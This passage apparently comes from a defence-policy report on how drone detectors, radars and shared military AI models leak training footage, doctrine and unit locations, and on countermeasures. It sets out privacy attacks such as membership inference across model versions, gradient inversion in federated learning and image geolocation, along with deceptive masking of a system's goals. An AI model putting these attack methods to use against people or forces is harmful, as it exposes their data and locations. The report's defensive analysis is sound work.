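The radar has fixed resources, and erratic movement in one direction increases the share it needs to track accurately in that direction.

The method comes from economics, where researchers infer what shoppers want from what they buy at different prices. According to Afriat's theorem, a utility that rises with every component of the response can explain the data exactly when there are numbers φ_k and λ_k > 0 that satisfy

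φ_s − φ_k − λ_k · α_k·(β_s − β_k) ≤ 0

for every pair of observations k and s. Here φ_k stands for the utility of response k, and λ_k for the extra utility that a slightly larger budget would bring. Each observation adds inequalities, and standard software can check whether any solution is left. The result is a set of possible utilities. Krishnamurthy argues that a single best estimate would not be useful, because any increasing function of a valid utility is also valid. The set can still predict how the radar will respond next.

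The data can also show that no such utility exists. Suppose each unit of accuracy uses 0.5 of the radar's resource budget in one direction and 0.25 in another, and the radar chooses 1.6 units in the first and 0.8 in the second. When the two rates swap, it chooses 0.8 and 1.6. It uses its whole budget of 1 both times, although the other combination would have used only 0.8. These choices contradict each other, so the radar isn't pursuing one fixed goal within this budget. *Multi-Agent Inverse Learning for Sensor Networks* (Snow and Krishnamurthy, 2025) points out that some utility always fits a single observation, so it takes at least two to find such a contradiction.

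A radar may behave inconsistently because it is doing several jobs. To account for this, *Deep multi-intentional inverse reinforcement learning for cognitive multi-function radar inverse cognition* (2024) sorts the observed behaviour into groups and estimates a separate reward for each.

Snow and Krishnamurthy consider a radar that tracks a group of drones. They call the drones coordinated if no drone could do better at its own goal without making another do worse. The radar's operator tests whether any set of goals, one per drone, would make all the recorded movements coordinated. If so, the operator can reconstruct possible goals and use them to forecast the drones' next moves. Radar tracks alone could therefore reveal how a swarm divides its work. Their work is a tutorial, not a field test. Real tracks would be noisier, and the operator would be less certain of the drones' constraints.

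### Models trained on movement logs

A force might train a model on the logged positions of its own vehicles to predict where they will be needed next. Kouam, Boyadzhiev and Rieck (2026), in *Secrets Everywhere*, measured how strongly such models memorise individual tracks. They used phone location data from Shanghai, Shenzhen and an urban area in Japan, and trained each model on 2,000 three-day tracks. They then ranked each training track against similarly shaped tracks that were not in its training data, using the probability the model assigned to each track.

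If a model had learned only general habits of movement, about 10% of the training tracks should land in the top tenth of their rankings. With a simple neural network, 22% did in Shanghai, 67% in Shenzhen and 89% in Japan. Part of this gap may arise because the model has learned which places appear in its training tracks. The Japanese data cover more than 30,000 locations, many of which are missing from the 2,000 tracks used to train a model. That would still be a problem for a brigade, which needs to hide the places its vehicles visit as well as their routes.

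In the Shenzhen data, the model memorised people with regular routines most strongly and people who roamed widely least. Image models tend to memorise unusual records instead. The difference probably arises because a routine repeats the same few places many times within one track. In military data, a supply truck that takes the same road every morning would be similarly exposed.

Kouam and colleagues also simulated an attacker who knows the first 6, 12 or 24 hours of a track and uses the model to search for the rest. Strongly memorised tracks generally took fewer attempts to recover. In Shanghai, an attacker who knew someone's home could also find their workplace more easily if the model had memorised the pair. An enemy might similarly start from a known launch site and look for the depot that supplies it. Both effects of memorisation varied in strength between datasets. *Where have you been?*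 (2023) describes a similar attack on models that recommend places. It uses only 50 queries to look for a user's most visited location, so a limit of a few hundred queries per day would not stop it.

The amount of memorisation varied widely between models. The table shows six of the models that Kouam and colleagues tested on the Shenzhen data. The last column gives the average position of a training track in its ranking. Without memorisation this would be around 50%, and a lower figure means more memorisation.

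| Model | Next location predicted correctly | Average position of training tracks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMove, which compares the current day with earlier ones | 92.7% | 28% |
| Markov chain, which uses only the last two locations | 91.3% | 25% |
| Simple neural network, 72 hours of history | 90.0% | 7% |
| Simple neural network, 24 hours of history | 89.7% | 10% |
| LSTPM, which combines long-term and recent habits | 86.5% | 32% |
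| Graph-Flashback, a very small network | 32.0% | 5% |

The most accurate model was among those that memorised least, and the least accurate model memorised most. A ministry that compares several designs may therefore be able to reduce this leakage without losing accuracy. It should not rely on planted test records for this comparison, because when Kouam and colleagues planted a track of random locations, the model's score on it was a poor guide to how strongly it had memorised real tracks. Routes from the same units that were left out of training would be a better basis for comparison.

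Planning assistants and drones can also learn by imitating the actions recorded in logs. Training raises the probability of whatever action the crew took in each situation, so the model picks up the crew's habits, whether or not they help. If crews usually circle to the left before attacking, the drone will tend to do so too. The results on routine movement suggest that such habits would be among the easiest to learn, but those results come from models that predict locations, and the percentages may not hold for models that steer a vehicle. Imitation could make a habit easier to spot even if the model memorises no single flight, because the enemy would see hundreds of drones with the same model repeat it.

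### Randomising and misleading

The obvious defence is to act less predictably. Suppose a drone patrols three areas worth 3, 2 and 1 points, and picks each with a probability proportional to e^(λ × value), which makes its choices as random as possible for a given average value. With λ = 1, the areas receive 67%, 24% and 9% of its visits. With λ = 0.1, they receive 37%, 33% and 30%. The drone then averages only 2.07 points per visit, compared with 3 if it always visited the best area, but the order of the shares still matches the order of the values.

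Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) proved in *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* that whenever a system acts as randomly as it can while keeping its average reward above a minimum, someone who knows its long-run behaviour can recover a reward that ranks all policies in the right order. Lowering the minimum doesn't help unless the system ends up acting purely at random.

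Randomness can still delay an enemy's inferences. In the patrol example, an enemy needs about 16 flights to tell the top two areas apart with reasonable confidence when λ = 1, and about 2,200 when λ = 0.1. The delay was much shorter in simulations by Chirra and colleagues. After ten demonstrations, each containing a series of decisions, the observer could recover a reward whose best policy was nearly as good as that of the true reward, even when the system had given up much of its performance.

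They propose misleading the observer instead. The system gets a second reward for behaving unlike its best policy, and maximises it without letting the average true reward fall below a minimum. If the second reward in the patrol example favoured the least valuable area and the minimum were 2.4, the drone would make 70% of its visits to the most valuable area, 30% to the least valuable and none to the middle one. The enemy would still identify the most valuable area but misjudge the order of the other two. To make the least valuable area look the most valuable, the drone would need to let its average reward fall below 2, a loss of more than a third.

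In two simulated grid worlds, the correlation between the recovered reward and the true one was 0.03 and 0.05 with the best version of this method, compared with 0.09 and 0.11 for an existing method that adds noise during training. In randomly generated environments the two methods were about equal, at 0.30 and 0.31. A version with a different second reward did worse than the noise method in all three settings, so the results depend on the kind of misdirection. The main advantage over noise is that the loss of performance is predictable, because the user sets the minimum in advance. But the minimum applies to average performance, and a single flight can do much worse.

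Radars can mislead in a similar way. *How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, 2022) describes a radar that changes its responses until its true utility only just satisfies Afriat's inequalities. The true utility then lies at the edge of the set of utilities that fit the radar's responses, where an analyst would have little confidence in it. The designer chooses how far to shrink the margin by which the inequalities hold, and the method finds the responses that sacrifice the least performance. In simulations with 50 probes, small losses in performance hid the utility well, but one of the two utilities tested for adapting the radar's signal required changes about ten times smaller than the other, so a designer would have to work out the performance loss for each radar.

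Jain, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2024), in *Fisher Information Approach for Masking the Sensing Plan*, instead limit how precisely an observer can estimate the radar's behaviour. For a single unknown number θ, n independent observations allow an unbiased estimate no more precise than

variance ≥ 1 / (n · I(θ)),

where I(θ) is the *Fisher information*, a measure of how much one observation reveals about θ. Halving it means the enemy needs twice as many observations for the same precision. Their simulated radar had ten levels of signal quality and four modes, namely fine and coarse versions of scanning and tracking. One masked plan changed the total operating cost by around 20%. It used coarse tracking 70% to 95% of the time, depending on signal quality, so an observer would rarely see the other modes. The observer's estimate of how the radar moved between states was also less accurate than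 when the radar maximised randomness.

Masking may fail against an enemy who expects it. *How can a Cognitive Radar Mask its Cognition?* (2021), which describes an early version of the scheme based on Afriat's inequalities, left that case to future work, and so did Pattanayak and colleagues a year later. Chirra and colleagues tested two observers who knew about the deception and tried to separate real goals from decoys. Both observers did worse than ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, but their methods were simple, and an intelligence service could combine the drone's behaviour with information from other sources.

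### Keeping doctrine out of exported models

A ministry can also limit what a policy contains. In the detour example, the developer could train the drone to accept w and j as inputs instead of fixing them in its weights, and the crew could load their values before each flight. A captured drone would then reveal how its commander weighed risk on one mission, but not how the whole force usually weighs it. Foreign partners could receive the flying skills without Ukraine's settings and choose their own.

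This requires training across the full range of settings, and the drone may perform somewhat worse at any one of them than a specialised model would. That loss has to be measured in tests on the actual drone. Leaving more decisions to a human operator keeps even more doctrine off the drone, but it doesn't suit the jam-resistant systems that interest Britain, because a drone without a radio link can't receive instructions.

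Keeping the drone's route settings out of the model's weights does not protect them from an enemy who only watches it fly. If commanders load the same settings for every flight, the Russians can infer them from the routes just as they could if the settings were in the weights. To prevent this, commanders would have to vary the settings between flights, and on some flights the drone would then cross open ground it should have avoided.

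## What successive model versions and shared updates reveal

Russian crews keep changing their vehicles and tactics, so a detector trained in spring needs new footage by summer. When its developers release an update, an observer who kept the old version can compare the two. Most of what both versions learned from the old footage cancels out, and the remaining differences give clues about the footage added since.

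Simple averages show why. Suppose an observer works out that 20% of a model's first million training frames were thermal, and that the share rose to 22% after the developers added 50,000 frames. The share among the new frames is then

(1,050,000 × 0.22 − 1,000,000 × 0.20) / 50,000 = 0.62

The overall share of thermal frames rose by only two percentage points, but 62% of the new frames are thermal, perhaps because a shipment of thermal cameras has reached the front. *How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Models* (Jagielski, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar example to explain why updates expose individual records. The average of a very large dataset reveals almost nothing about any one record, but two successive averages give the average of the small batch added between them, which can reveal much more.

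Subtraction can also magnify errors. If the observer's first estimate is one point too high and the second is one point too low, the result is off by 41 points. If both are one point too high, the result is only one point too high. The observer should therefore test both versions in exactly the same way, which makes the errors more likely to be equal.

### Experiments on updated models

Salem, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019), in *Updates-Leak*, sent the same 100 inputs to a classifier before and after an update and recorded how its confidences changed. They trained another model to infer the new data from these changes, using examples from a shadow model that they had updated in 10,000 different ways with known data. When the update consisted of one small everyday photograph, the inference model identified its label correctly 96% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

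With 100 new photographs, the attack identified their most common label only 29% of the time, though that was still almost three times the rate of guessing. It did much better on a dataset of places in New York, described by how many people checked in there at each hour of the week. It was right 89% of the time, even with a shadow model built from places in Los Angeles. An enemy may therefore not need footage from the same stretch of front. But a real military update would probably contain thousands of frames, and Salem and colleagues tested no update larger than 100 records.

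Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, recovered text. They trained a language model on Reddit comments, then retrained it with 940 messages added from a newsgroup on Middle Eastern politics. To find the new text, they gave each phrase a *differential score*, which adds up how much more likely each of its words became:

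DS = [M′(t₁) − M(t₁)] + [M′(t₂ | t₁) − M(t₂ | t₁)] + …

Here M and M′ are the probabilities that the old and new versions give to each word, given the words before it. A search based on this kind of score, starting from "Turkey", ranked "Turkey searched an American plane" second, although the phrase occurs only six times in the messages and never in the Reddit comments. The same search with the new version alone did not rank it in the top 10,000. If a ministry retrained a language model every month on new intelligence reports, someone with two versions could use this method to look for phrases from the latest reports.

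Comparing versions also makes membership inference easier. Jagielski and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 1,000 pictures of clothing and then added ten more. An attacker with only the updated version could tell the new pictures from unused ones 52% of the time, barely better than chance, but one with both versions was right 79% of the time. In another test, they updated a model trained on everyday photographs eight times. The attacker correctly identified both whether a picture had been used and in which update 38% of the time, compared with 6% for guessing. An enemy could use such an attack to work out roughly when Ukraine obtained a recording.

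The footage that makes an update necessary may also be the most exposed. As the new pictures shifted from aeroplanes to cars and from cats to birds, the attack's accuracy rose from 56% for a slight shift to 69% for a complete one. After the complete shift, 94% of the pictures it most confidently flagged as new were new, in a test with equal numbers of new and unused pictures. If only one candidate in 100 were new, about 14% of such flags would be right.

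An observer may need only one military version if the developer started from a public model, because the public model can serve as the old version. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) describes the shift in probabilities from the base model as a strong signal that a text was in the training data, and the attack on fine-tuned news models described earlier relied on this shift. In *Who Trained This Adapter?* (2026), comparing a service's answers with those of its public base model helped distinguish one adapter from others trained independently, with an AUC of 0.94. An enemy might use this comparison to recognise the same model in drones from two manufacturers.

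Removing data can expose it as well. If the ministry withdraws one brigade's footage because it is too sensitive, anyone with the model versions from before and after the removal can look for what got worse. *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes an attack that recovers deleted records almost perfectly from linear regression models. A detector is far more complex, so recovery that precise is unlikely, but a drop in performance on one kind of terrain could still be visible. The same problem arises if the ministry leaves footage from one sector out of an export model. A partner who also obtains the domestic model can compare the two to see what Ukraine withheld.

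### What a jump in performance could mean

Suppose Russian analysts recover drones carrying the March and April versions of a Ukrainian detector, and test both on the same 400 pictures of a jamming truck. The March version finds the truck in 62% of them and the April version in 81%, while the results for other vehicles barely move. If the pictures are independent, the standard error of the difference is about

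√( 0.62 × 0.38 / 400 + 0.81 × 0.19 / 400 ) ≈ 0.031

The rise of 0.19 is about six standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Using the same pictures for both versions usually makes the comparison more precise. But frames from one video are not independent. If the 400 pictures come from 40 clips, and the detector tends to succeed or fail on a whole clip, the analysts effectively have 40 tests, and the rise is only about 1.9 standard errors.

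Even if the rise is real, it doesn't prove that Ukraine filmed many of these trucks in March. Other changes could have had the same effect:

- Annotators went back over old footage and marked trucks they had missed.
- The developer repeated the existing truck frames during training, or gave errors on them more weight.
- The developer added synthetic pictures, photographs of a captured truck, or footage from an ally.
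- The developer lowered the confidence at which the detector reports a truck. It would then also raise more false alarms, which the analysts can check with pictures that contain no trucks.
- The new version handles small objects better, and drones usually film this truck from far away. Other distant vehicles should then have improved too.

The analysts can narrow the list of possible causes by sorting their test pictures into groups and measuring the gain on each. If the whole gain comes from trucks with a camouflage pattern that first appeared in March, relabelling older footage can't explain it, and new training pictures become a much more likely cause.

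Whatever the cause, the truck has become easier for this detector to find, so Russian crews have reason to hide it better. Most of the explanations also suggest that Ukraine considers the truck an important target.

### How federated learning works

In federated learning, units exchange updates before a model is finished. Militaries are interested because a brigade or an ally could help train a shared model without handing over its footage, and a drone with a poor link wouldn't have to transmit its video. In *Synthetic and federated training*, Thomas (July 2026) reported that militaries were increasingly considering real-time battlefield learning for drones. It may still be rare. In *AI development, training at the tactical edge inches towards reality*, an undated article for the defence publisher Janes, Munoz described training near the front as "relatively non-existent" with the AI systems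 then in use, though an executive at the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton expected it to become more common.

One round among several brigades works as follows.

1. A central server sends the current weights θ to every brigade.
2. Brigade k trains the model on its own footage for an agreed number of steps and ends up with weights θₖ.
3. It sends back only the change, Δₖ = θₖ − θ.
4. The server averages the changes, usually giving more weight to brigades with more frames, and adds the average to θ.
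5. The server sends out the new weights, and the next round begins.

The server therefore receives a separate update from each brigade in every round, often based on little footage. If a brigade takes only one training step, its update is the gradient of the model's error on one batch of frames, multiplied by −η.

### Turning a gradient back into a picture

A gradient can reveal the exact input. An artificial neuron multiplies the pixel values x by weights w and adds a number b. If g is how steeply the error rises with the neuron's output, the gradient is g·x for the weights and g for b, so dividing the first by the second gives x. For a two-pixel picture with values 0.2 and 0.9, and g = 0.5, the gradient is 0.10 and 0.45 for the weights and 0.5 for b, and division returns 0.2 and 0.9. If the batch contains two pictures, their gradients add up, and division usually gives only a blend of the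 two.

In a network with many layers, attackers usually have to search instead. They start with random noise, compute the gradient it would produce, and adjust its pixels to make that gradient match the one they observed:

minimise over x: d( ∇L(x, y; θ), ∇L(x*, y*; θ) )

Here x* and y* are the real picture and its annotation, x and y are the attacker's guesses at them, and d measures the distance between the gradients. This attack is called *gradient inversion*.

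Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, proved an upper limit on the error of such a search. Part of the limit grows with the square root of the batch size and of the number of pixels, so going from one picture to 16 makes that part four times as large. The proof assumes a simpler problem than attacking a real network, but the attacks in their experiments also became less accurate with larger batches and higher-resolution images. They also found that taking several training steps before sending an update gives some protection by itself.

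The first test on detectors was encouraging for defenders. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) attacked three common designs, YOLOv8-nano, RetinaNet and DETR, under conditions that favoured the attacker, including the correct labels and an update from one training step on one picture. Under normal training, they recovered only noise or faint colour. They recovered faint shapes only from YOLOv8-nano, and only by fixing the statistics that the model normally recalculates from each batch during training. From Swin-T, an image classifier, they recovered a partly recognisable picture at a batch size of one, but only noise at a batch size of two.

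Most of these researchers work at Scaleout, a federated-learning company. They tested each setting on one picture, and their YOLOv8-nano had random starting weights. They also excluded attackers who use an image generator trained on similar pictures. Such a generator can improve reconstructions considerably, and an intelligence service with years of aerial footage could train one.

A newer attack, described in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026), works on much larger batches. It calculates the pictures directly instead of searching for them. The method borrows from codes that repair damaged data, where a decoder subtracts each recovered item from the mixtures containing it, and this can expose the next item. An attacker who only observed an honestly trained network recovered 94–100% of the pictures in batches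 of up to 128, from one round with a single training step.

The two findings may be compatible, because direct calculation depends on particular network structures, such as a wide layer that connects every input to every neuron. Detectors built mostly from other kinds of layers may not have such a layer in a useful place. A ministry should still test its own detector against both kinds of attack rather than rely on large batches alone.

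Sending only an adapter doesn't reliably prevent others from recovering the training images. Guo and colleagues could recover small images from adapter updates, but not large ones. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) tested a stronger method on adapters for another kind of image model. With four images per batch, the method raised the structural similarity between recovered and real images from 0.13 to 0.63, where 1 means identical. The improvement was smaller with 16 or 32 images per batch.

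A dishonest server can send out weights designed to make it easier to reconstruct training data from the returned updates. Earlier attacks of this kind often altered the network's design, which participants can notice. *ARES* (2026) describes an attack that works on large batches without altering the design. Participants should therefore check the weights as well as the design before they train. *Hear No Evil* (2025) proposes a statistical check for this and argues that, with it, such attacks are not a serious threat in practice, but the paper predates ARES.

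### Inferring what one brigade's data look like

An update may reveal what kind of footage a brigade used, even when nobody can recover a picture from it. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) describes an attack by Luca Melis and colleagues that infers properties of the training data unrelated to the model's task. The attacker uses the current shared model to compute updates from two sets of their own data, one with the property and one without. A classifier trained on these updates then predicts whether another participant's update came from data with the property. In a more active version, the attacker also trains the shared model to separate the two kinds of data, which makes the property easier to detect.

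An ally could use this to estimate whether a brigade trained on thermal footage in a given round. Property inference on a finished model gives one estimate for the whole dataset, but with shared updates the ally could follow one brigade from round to round. If the brigade's updates show signs of thermal footage in June but not in August, the brigade may have received thermal cameras and then lost them, or it may have changed which footage it selects for training.

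### Secure aggregation

*Secure aggregation* lets the server add up the brigades' updates without seeing any of them separately. Keith Bonawitz and colleagues at Google published a widely used method in 2017. Each pair of brigades agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, for every weight. One brigade adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it. The table shows this for one weight, with masks of 30 between brigades A and B, 12 between A and C, and 25 between B and C.

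| Brigade | Real update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +30 +12 | 46 |
| B | 7 | −30 +25 | 2 |
| C | −2 | −12 −25 | −39 |
| Sum | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The server receives only the last column, from which it can calculate that the updates add up to 9, but not that A's was 4. Real systems use arithmetic that wraps around at a large number, like the hours on a clock, so a masked number reveals nothing about the real one.

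If C's link fails after the brigades have agreed on their masks, the masks that A and B share with C no longer cancel, and the server gets 48 instead of 11. To prepare for this, each brigade splits the key behind its masks into pieces and gives them to the others. If C drops out, enough of the other brigades can together help the server remove C's masks. But if C's message is merely late, the server could use the key to unmask it when it arrives. Each brigade therefore adds a second, private mask, and the others help remove either its shared masks or its private one, but never both.

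The server still gets the sum, as does everyone who receives the new model. If the brigades collectively start using more thermal footage, secure aggregation doesn't hide the change. Summing many updates should make inversion harder, since the sum acts like a larger batch, but the results of Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi show that large batches can't guarantee safety.

Secure aggregation does not protect two participants from each other. If Britain and Ukraine train a model together with equal weight, and the average change in one weight is 3 while Britain's own was 4, Ukraine's must have been 2. In a larger group, all the members but one can work out the remaining member's update by pooling their own. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues, 2025) also warns that participants who collude can get around secure aggregation. A dishonest server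 could work out a brigade's update by inventing the other participants, so that the brigade believes it is one of ten when the other nine are fake. Brigades can prevent this by having an authority they trust, rather than the server, confirm who belongs to the group.

Changes in membership also weaken it. If C takes part on Monday but not on Tuesday, subtracting Tuesday's sum from Monday's gives an estimate of C's update. The estimate is rough because A and B also train on different footage each day, but it could improve over many rounds. A fixed group with a high minimum size would make C's update much harder to estimate.

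### Who sends updates, when and from where

When and where a unit sends updates can reveal its habits, even if nobody can read them. Suppose a brigade normally sends an update every night after its crews return. It goes silent for four nights, then resumes through a relay 60 kilometres further south. The server's operator can infer that the brigade has moved. If the brigade sends updates only after missions with useful footage, the gaps between them also show how often it flies.

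An enemy outside the network may see some of this by detecting radio transmissions. The 25-million-weight detector from the earlier example produces a 50 MB update, which takes almost seven minutes to send at one megabit per second, while an adapter with 500,000 weights takes eight seconds. Sending less gives an enemy less time to locate the transmitter, and sending over a cable or from a rear headquarters avoids transmitting near the front.

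A brigade can hide whether it has new footage by sending an update in every round. With secure aggregation, an all-zero update looks the same as a real one after masking. This uses extra bandwidth, and a unit that is moving or under attack may be unable to keep to the schedule just when its silence would reveal the most.

### Choosing when and how to release updates

The date of a release can also leak information. If a new detector reaches Ukrainian drones two days after a new Russian vehicle first appears, Russia can guess that Ukraine has filmed it. With a fixed monthly schedule, including releases in months when little has changed, the date reveals nothing. But footage then waits about two weeks on average for the next version, while Russian crews benefit from a disguise that Ukraine has already learned to recognize. The ministry could shorten the wait with weekly releases, but this would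 give an enemy more versions to compare. An emergency release would stand out more against a fixed schedule than it would without one.

Adding more footage in each update makes ordinary records harder to pick out. In the experiment with pictures of clothing, the attack's accuracy fell from 79% to 70% as the update grew from 10 pictures to 320. Larger updates may protect rare records less. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues added an invented phrase to the new data, along with increasing amounts of harmless text. When they retrained the model from scratch, the phrase's differential score stayed at about 0.23 whether they added no harmless text or as much as the original dataset contained. A single picture of a secret weapon might therefore be as exposed in a large update as in a small one.

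Developers can also continue training the old version instead of retraining from scratch. This usually costs less, but it raised the planted phrase's score to between 0.34 and 0.52. Jagielski and colleagues found that for small updates, continuing on old and new data together generally leaked less than continuing on the new data alone. For large updates, the reverse was true. The update size at which the result reversed varied between datasets, so a ministry would have to measure it on its own detector.

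Adding a second training stage helped most. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues trained on the new data, then trained further on harmless text and treated only the final version as released. The planted phrase's score fell from 0.46 to 0.01. For a detector, the second stage could use older or declassified footage. This might make the detector less accurate on the new target, which the ministry would have to check. The version from between the stages must never leave the platform.

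Training fewer weights may also reduce leakage. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) tracked membership leakage in image models over 100 passes through the data, on a scale where zero means none. The estimate reached 0.45 to 0.50 when developers fine-tuned all the weights of a pretrained model, but stayed below 0.09 when they trained only its last layer. However, training only the last layer may not be enough for a model to learn a new disguise, and low membership leakage doesn't mean the mix of footage is hidden.

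The ministry should also replace old versions on all its drones at about the same time, so that Russia has fewer versions to capture. It can't recall the ones Russia already has, so before each release it should compare the new version with every earlier one that may have been lost.

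## Delaying, stripping and adding noise to the data

A model can't reveal a frame it wasn't trained on, so the earliest protections are applied to the data. The ministry can give a company fewer frames, strip details from them, release them late or replace them with artificial frames. The ministry can also add noise during training to limit how much the model learns from any one record.

### Training on less

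Avengers Labs already gives each company only the frames that fit its task. The ministry could also keep only one in twenty of those frames, which would cut a 200-frame flight to ten. Neighbouring frames from one flight are nearly identical, so this should reduce a detector's accuracy only slightly. It would probably also weaken memorisation, because the model would train on each scene fewer times.

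To find out how many frames a task needs, the ministry could train the same detector on 10%, 30% and 100% of them. If the scores were 0.79, 0.84 and 0.85, the last 70% of the frames would have added only 0.01, and most of them could stay in the archive. Detectors for common targets level off soonest. A detector for a new weapon with only forty pictures needs all forty, so thinning the data gives the least protection to the most sensitive frames.

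The ministry can also crop the frames. A square 200 pixels wide around a tank contains about 2% of a full high-definition frame and leaves out the bridge and the tree line behind it. But a detector also has to learn what isn't a tank, so the developer would need other backgrounds, perhaps from public aerial photographs. The detector might then raise more false alarms over real terrain.

Neither thinning the data evenly nor cropping images tightly hides the mix of sensors. If 30% of the frames are thermal, about 30% will still be thermal after thinning, and cropping doesn't change which type of sensor took an image.

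### Removing coordinates and overlays

Deleting the place and time fields doesn't reduce a detector's accuracy, because the detector works from the pixels. Drone video often also has the altitude, heading, time or coordinates overlaid on the picture. The ministry can cover this overlay with a plain block and lose only the pixels underneath. The block should be the same in every frame, because a block shaped to fit a particular display would reveal which type of drone took the picture.

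Stripped images still show the landscape, and software is getting good at locating it. *LocationAgent* (2026) reports that vegetation and terrain were the most common clues to a picture's location in tests on ordinary photographs. Much of the research on aerial pictures aims to help drones navigate when satellite signals are jammed, but the same software could locate an archived frame.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) at China's National University of Defense Technology matched thermal drone frames from around the city of Changsha to satellite photographs and a map of surface heights to locate the drone (*SCC-Loc*). When they already knew its position to within a square 600 metres wide, the average error was 9 metres. With a square 1,200 metres wide, the average error was 47 metres, mostly because of a few large mistakes, since the method still placed 83% of frames within 20 metres.

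The method also needs the drone's altitude, its heading and the tilt of its camera. An overlay often shows some of these numbers, so covering it makes the frame harder to locate. A larger search area does too. At 16 seconds per square, searching 1,000 square kilometres would take about three hours for each frame on one mid-range graphics card, and would return many more places that merely look alike. An enemy who knows which sector the footage came from has a much easier task.

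The camera in *SCC-Loc* looked straight down. *ScalLoc* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) located thermal video filmed at an angle, using only a flat satellite map, with an average error of 27 metres over 28,112 frames. It reconstructed the shape of the ground from neighbouring frames, which is another reason to release fewer of them. *SatFix* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much extra frames help. Given a known region about 630 metres wide, it placed 52% of single pictures within 50 metres of their true position, compared with about 2% for random guessing. Its median error was 46 metres with one picture and 22 metres with nine from the same flight. But the "drone" pictures came from Google Earth, and real ones would probably be harder to locate.

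Blurring the ground may not hide where a picture was taken if the skyline stays sharp. In *HorizonNet for visual terrain navigation*, Grelsson, Robinson and colleagues (2026) located an unmanned boat among islands with an average error of 2.5 metres by comparing the horizon in a 360-degree picture with elevation data. They needed no earlier pictures of the area.

None of these tests took place on a front line, where shelling changes the ground and one field can look much like the next. A ministry should still assume that someone who obtains a full frame can often work out where it was taken. Companies on Avengers Labs never handle the frames, but according to Livingstone, Ukraine had already shared combat-derived training data with allies before it admitted Britain to the platform. If that data included frames, they would be open to this kind of search.

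Stripping therefore gives a shared or stolen file some protection, but does much less to limit what a model reveals. Suri and Evans note that removing a sensitive attribute from a dataset doesn't prevent property inference, because other attributes correlate with it.

### Location logs without names

Livingstone reported that the Avengers dataset contains sensor data covering millions of object detections, as well as frames. Replacing unit names with random numbers doesn't make records like these anonymous if they keep a place and a time.

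*Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Verleysen and colleagues, 2013) examined 15 months of mobile phone records from 1.5 million people, which gave each person's position every hour, to the nearest antenna. Four points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out 95% of the people. An enemy who had seen a drone crew launch on four occasions might be able to pick out the crew's numbered record and see everywhere else the crew had been.

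Making the data coarser helps surprisingly little. de Montjoye and colleagues found that uniqueness falls roughly as the tenth root of the resolution:

uniqueness ∝ (coarseness)^(−1/10)

Making data ten times coarser leaves about 79% of their uniqueness, and making them a thousand times coarser leaves about half. Including more people in the dataset doesn't reliably protect them either. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* puts the risk at 22% or more for records accurate to about a square kilometre and an hour. The United Nations' Centre for Humanitarian Data uses 5% as the highest acceptable risk.

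*Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data* describes how such a record can be linked to a named person. New York released taxi journeys with disguised cab numbers, which other people then recovered. Press photographs of celebrities getting into cabs often showed the number, so anyone could look up where the celebrity had gone. A single social media photograph of a military vehicle with its markings visible could expose its movements in the same way.

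An army has far fewer units than a country has phone users, so each unit should be easier to single out. Vehicles in a convoy share a location track, though, so an enemy might identify the convoy without being able to tell its trucks apart. The ministry can leave tracks out of the data for a detector, which doesn't need them, but not out of the data for a model that predicts where vehicles will be needed.

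### Delaying release

Delay protects facts that expire, such as where a gun stood on Tuesday. It does little for facts that last, such as how far a thermal camera can see. Suppose a fact loses half its value to an enemy every h days. After a delay of D days, the share of its value that remains is

2^(−D/h)

The half-lives in this table are invented, but the order is realistic.

| Fact | Half-life | Value left after 30 days | Value left after 180 days |
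|---|---|---|---|
| Position of a mobile gun | 1 day | practically none | none |
| Location of a supply depot | 30 days | 50% | 2% |
| Hour at which crews change shift | 90 days | 79% | 25% |
| Range limit of a thermal camera | 3 years | 98% | 89% |
| How drones and artillery work together | 5 years | 99% | 93% |
| *Usefulness of pictures of a new disguise for training* | 60 days | 71% | 13% |

The last row shows the training value lost to delay. After six months, pictures of a new disguise would have lost most of their training value, but an enemy could still use nearly everything the footage shows about doctrine. Lengthening the delay is therefore a poor way to protect facts that change slowly, such as doctrine.

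The ministry could set different delays for different parts of the same footage. It might release tight crops of a newly disguised vehicle within days, but hold back the wide frames until the unit that filmed them has moved. Unlike a fixed delay, this protects a unit that stays in place longer than expected.

A force can make some lasting facts out of date by changing its behaviour. For example, a brigade can reschedule its morning shift change before footage showing the old time is released. The range of its cameras, however, stays the same until new ones arrive.

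### What artificial footage inherits

Synthetic data can come from a simulator, in which people build the scenes, or from a generator, a model trained on real footage to produce similar footage.

A simulator built without combat footage can't leak any, but it can still leak what its designers know. If they copy a real trench system, or give the simulated drones the altitudes and cameras that Ukrainian crews use, those facts pass into the pictures and perhaps into the model. Simulated pictures also differ from real ones in ways that tend to lower a detector's accuracy at the front. Developers often make up for this by finishing the training on real footage, but records used late in training are generally easier to identify as training data.

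A generator of artificial frames reproduces patterns in the real frames it was trained on. If 30% of the real frames are thermal, about 300,000 of a million artificial frames will be too, unless someone corrects the mix. The artificial frames also keep the gaps in the real data and the links between attributes, such as thermal cameras appearing mainly at night and over one kind of terrain. The generator may also have memorised some real frames and reproduce them, in which case a company that trains only on its output would receive copies of real records labelled as artificial.

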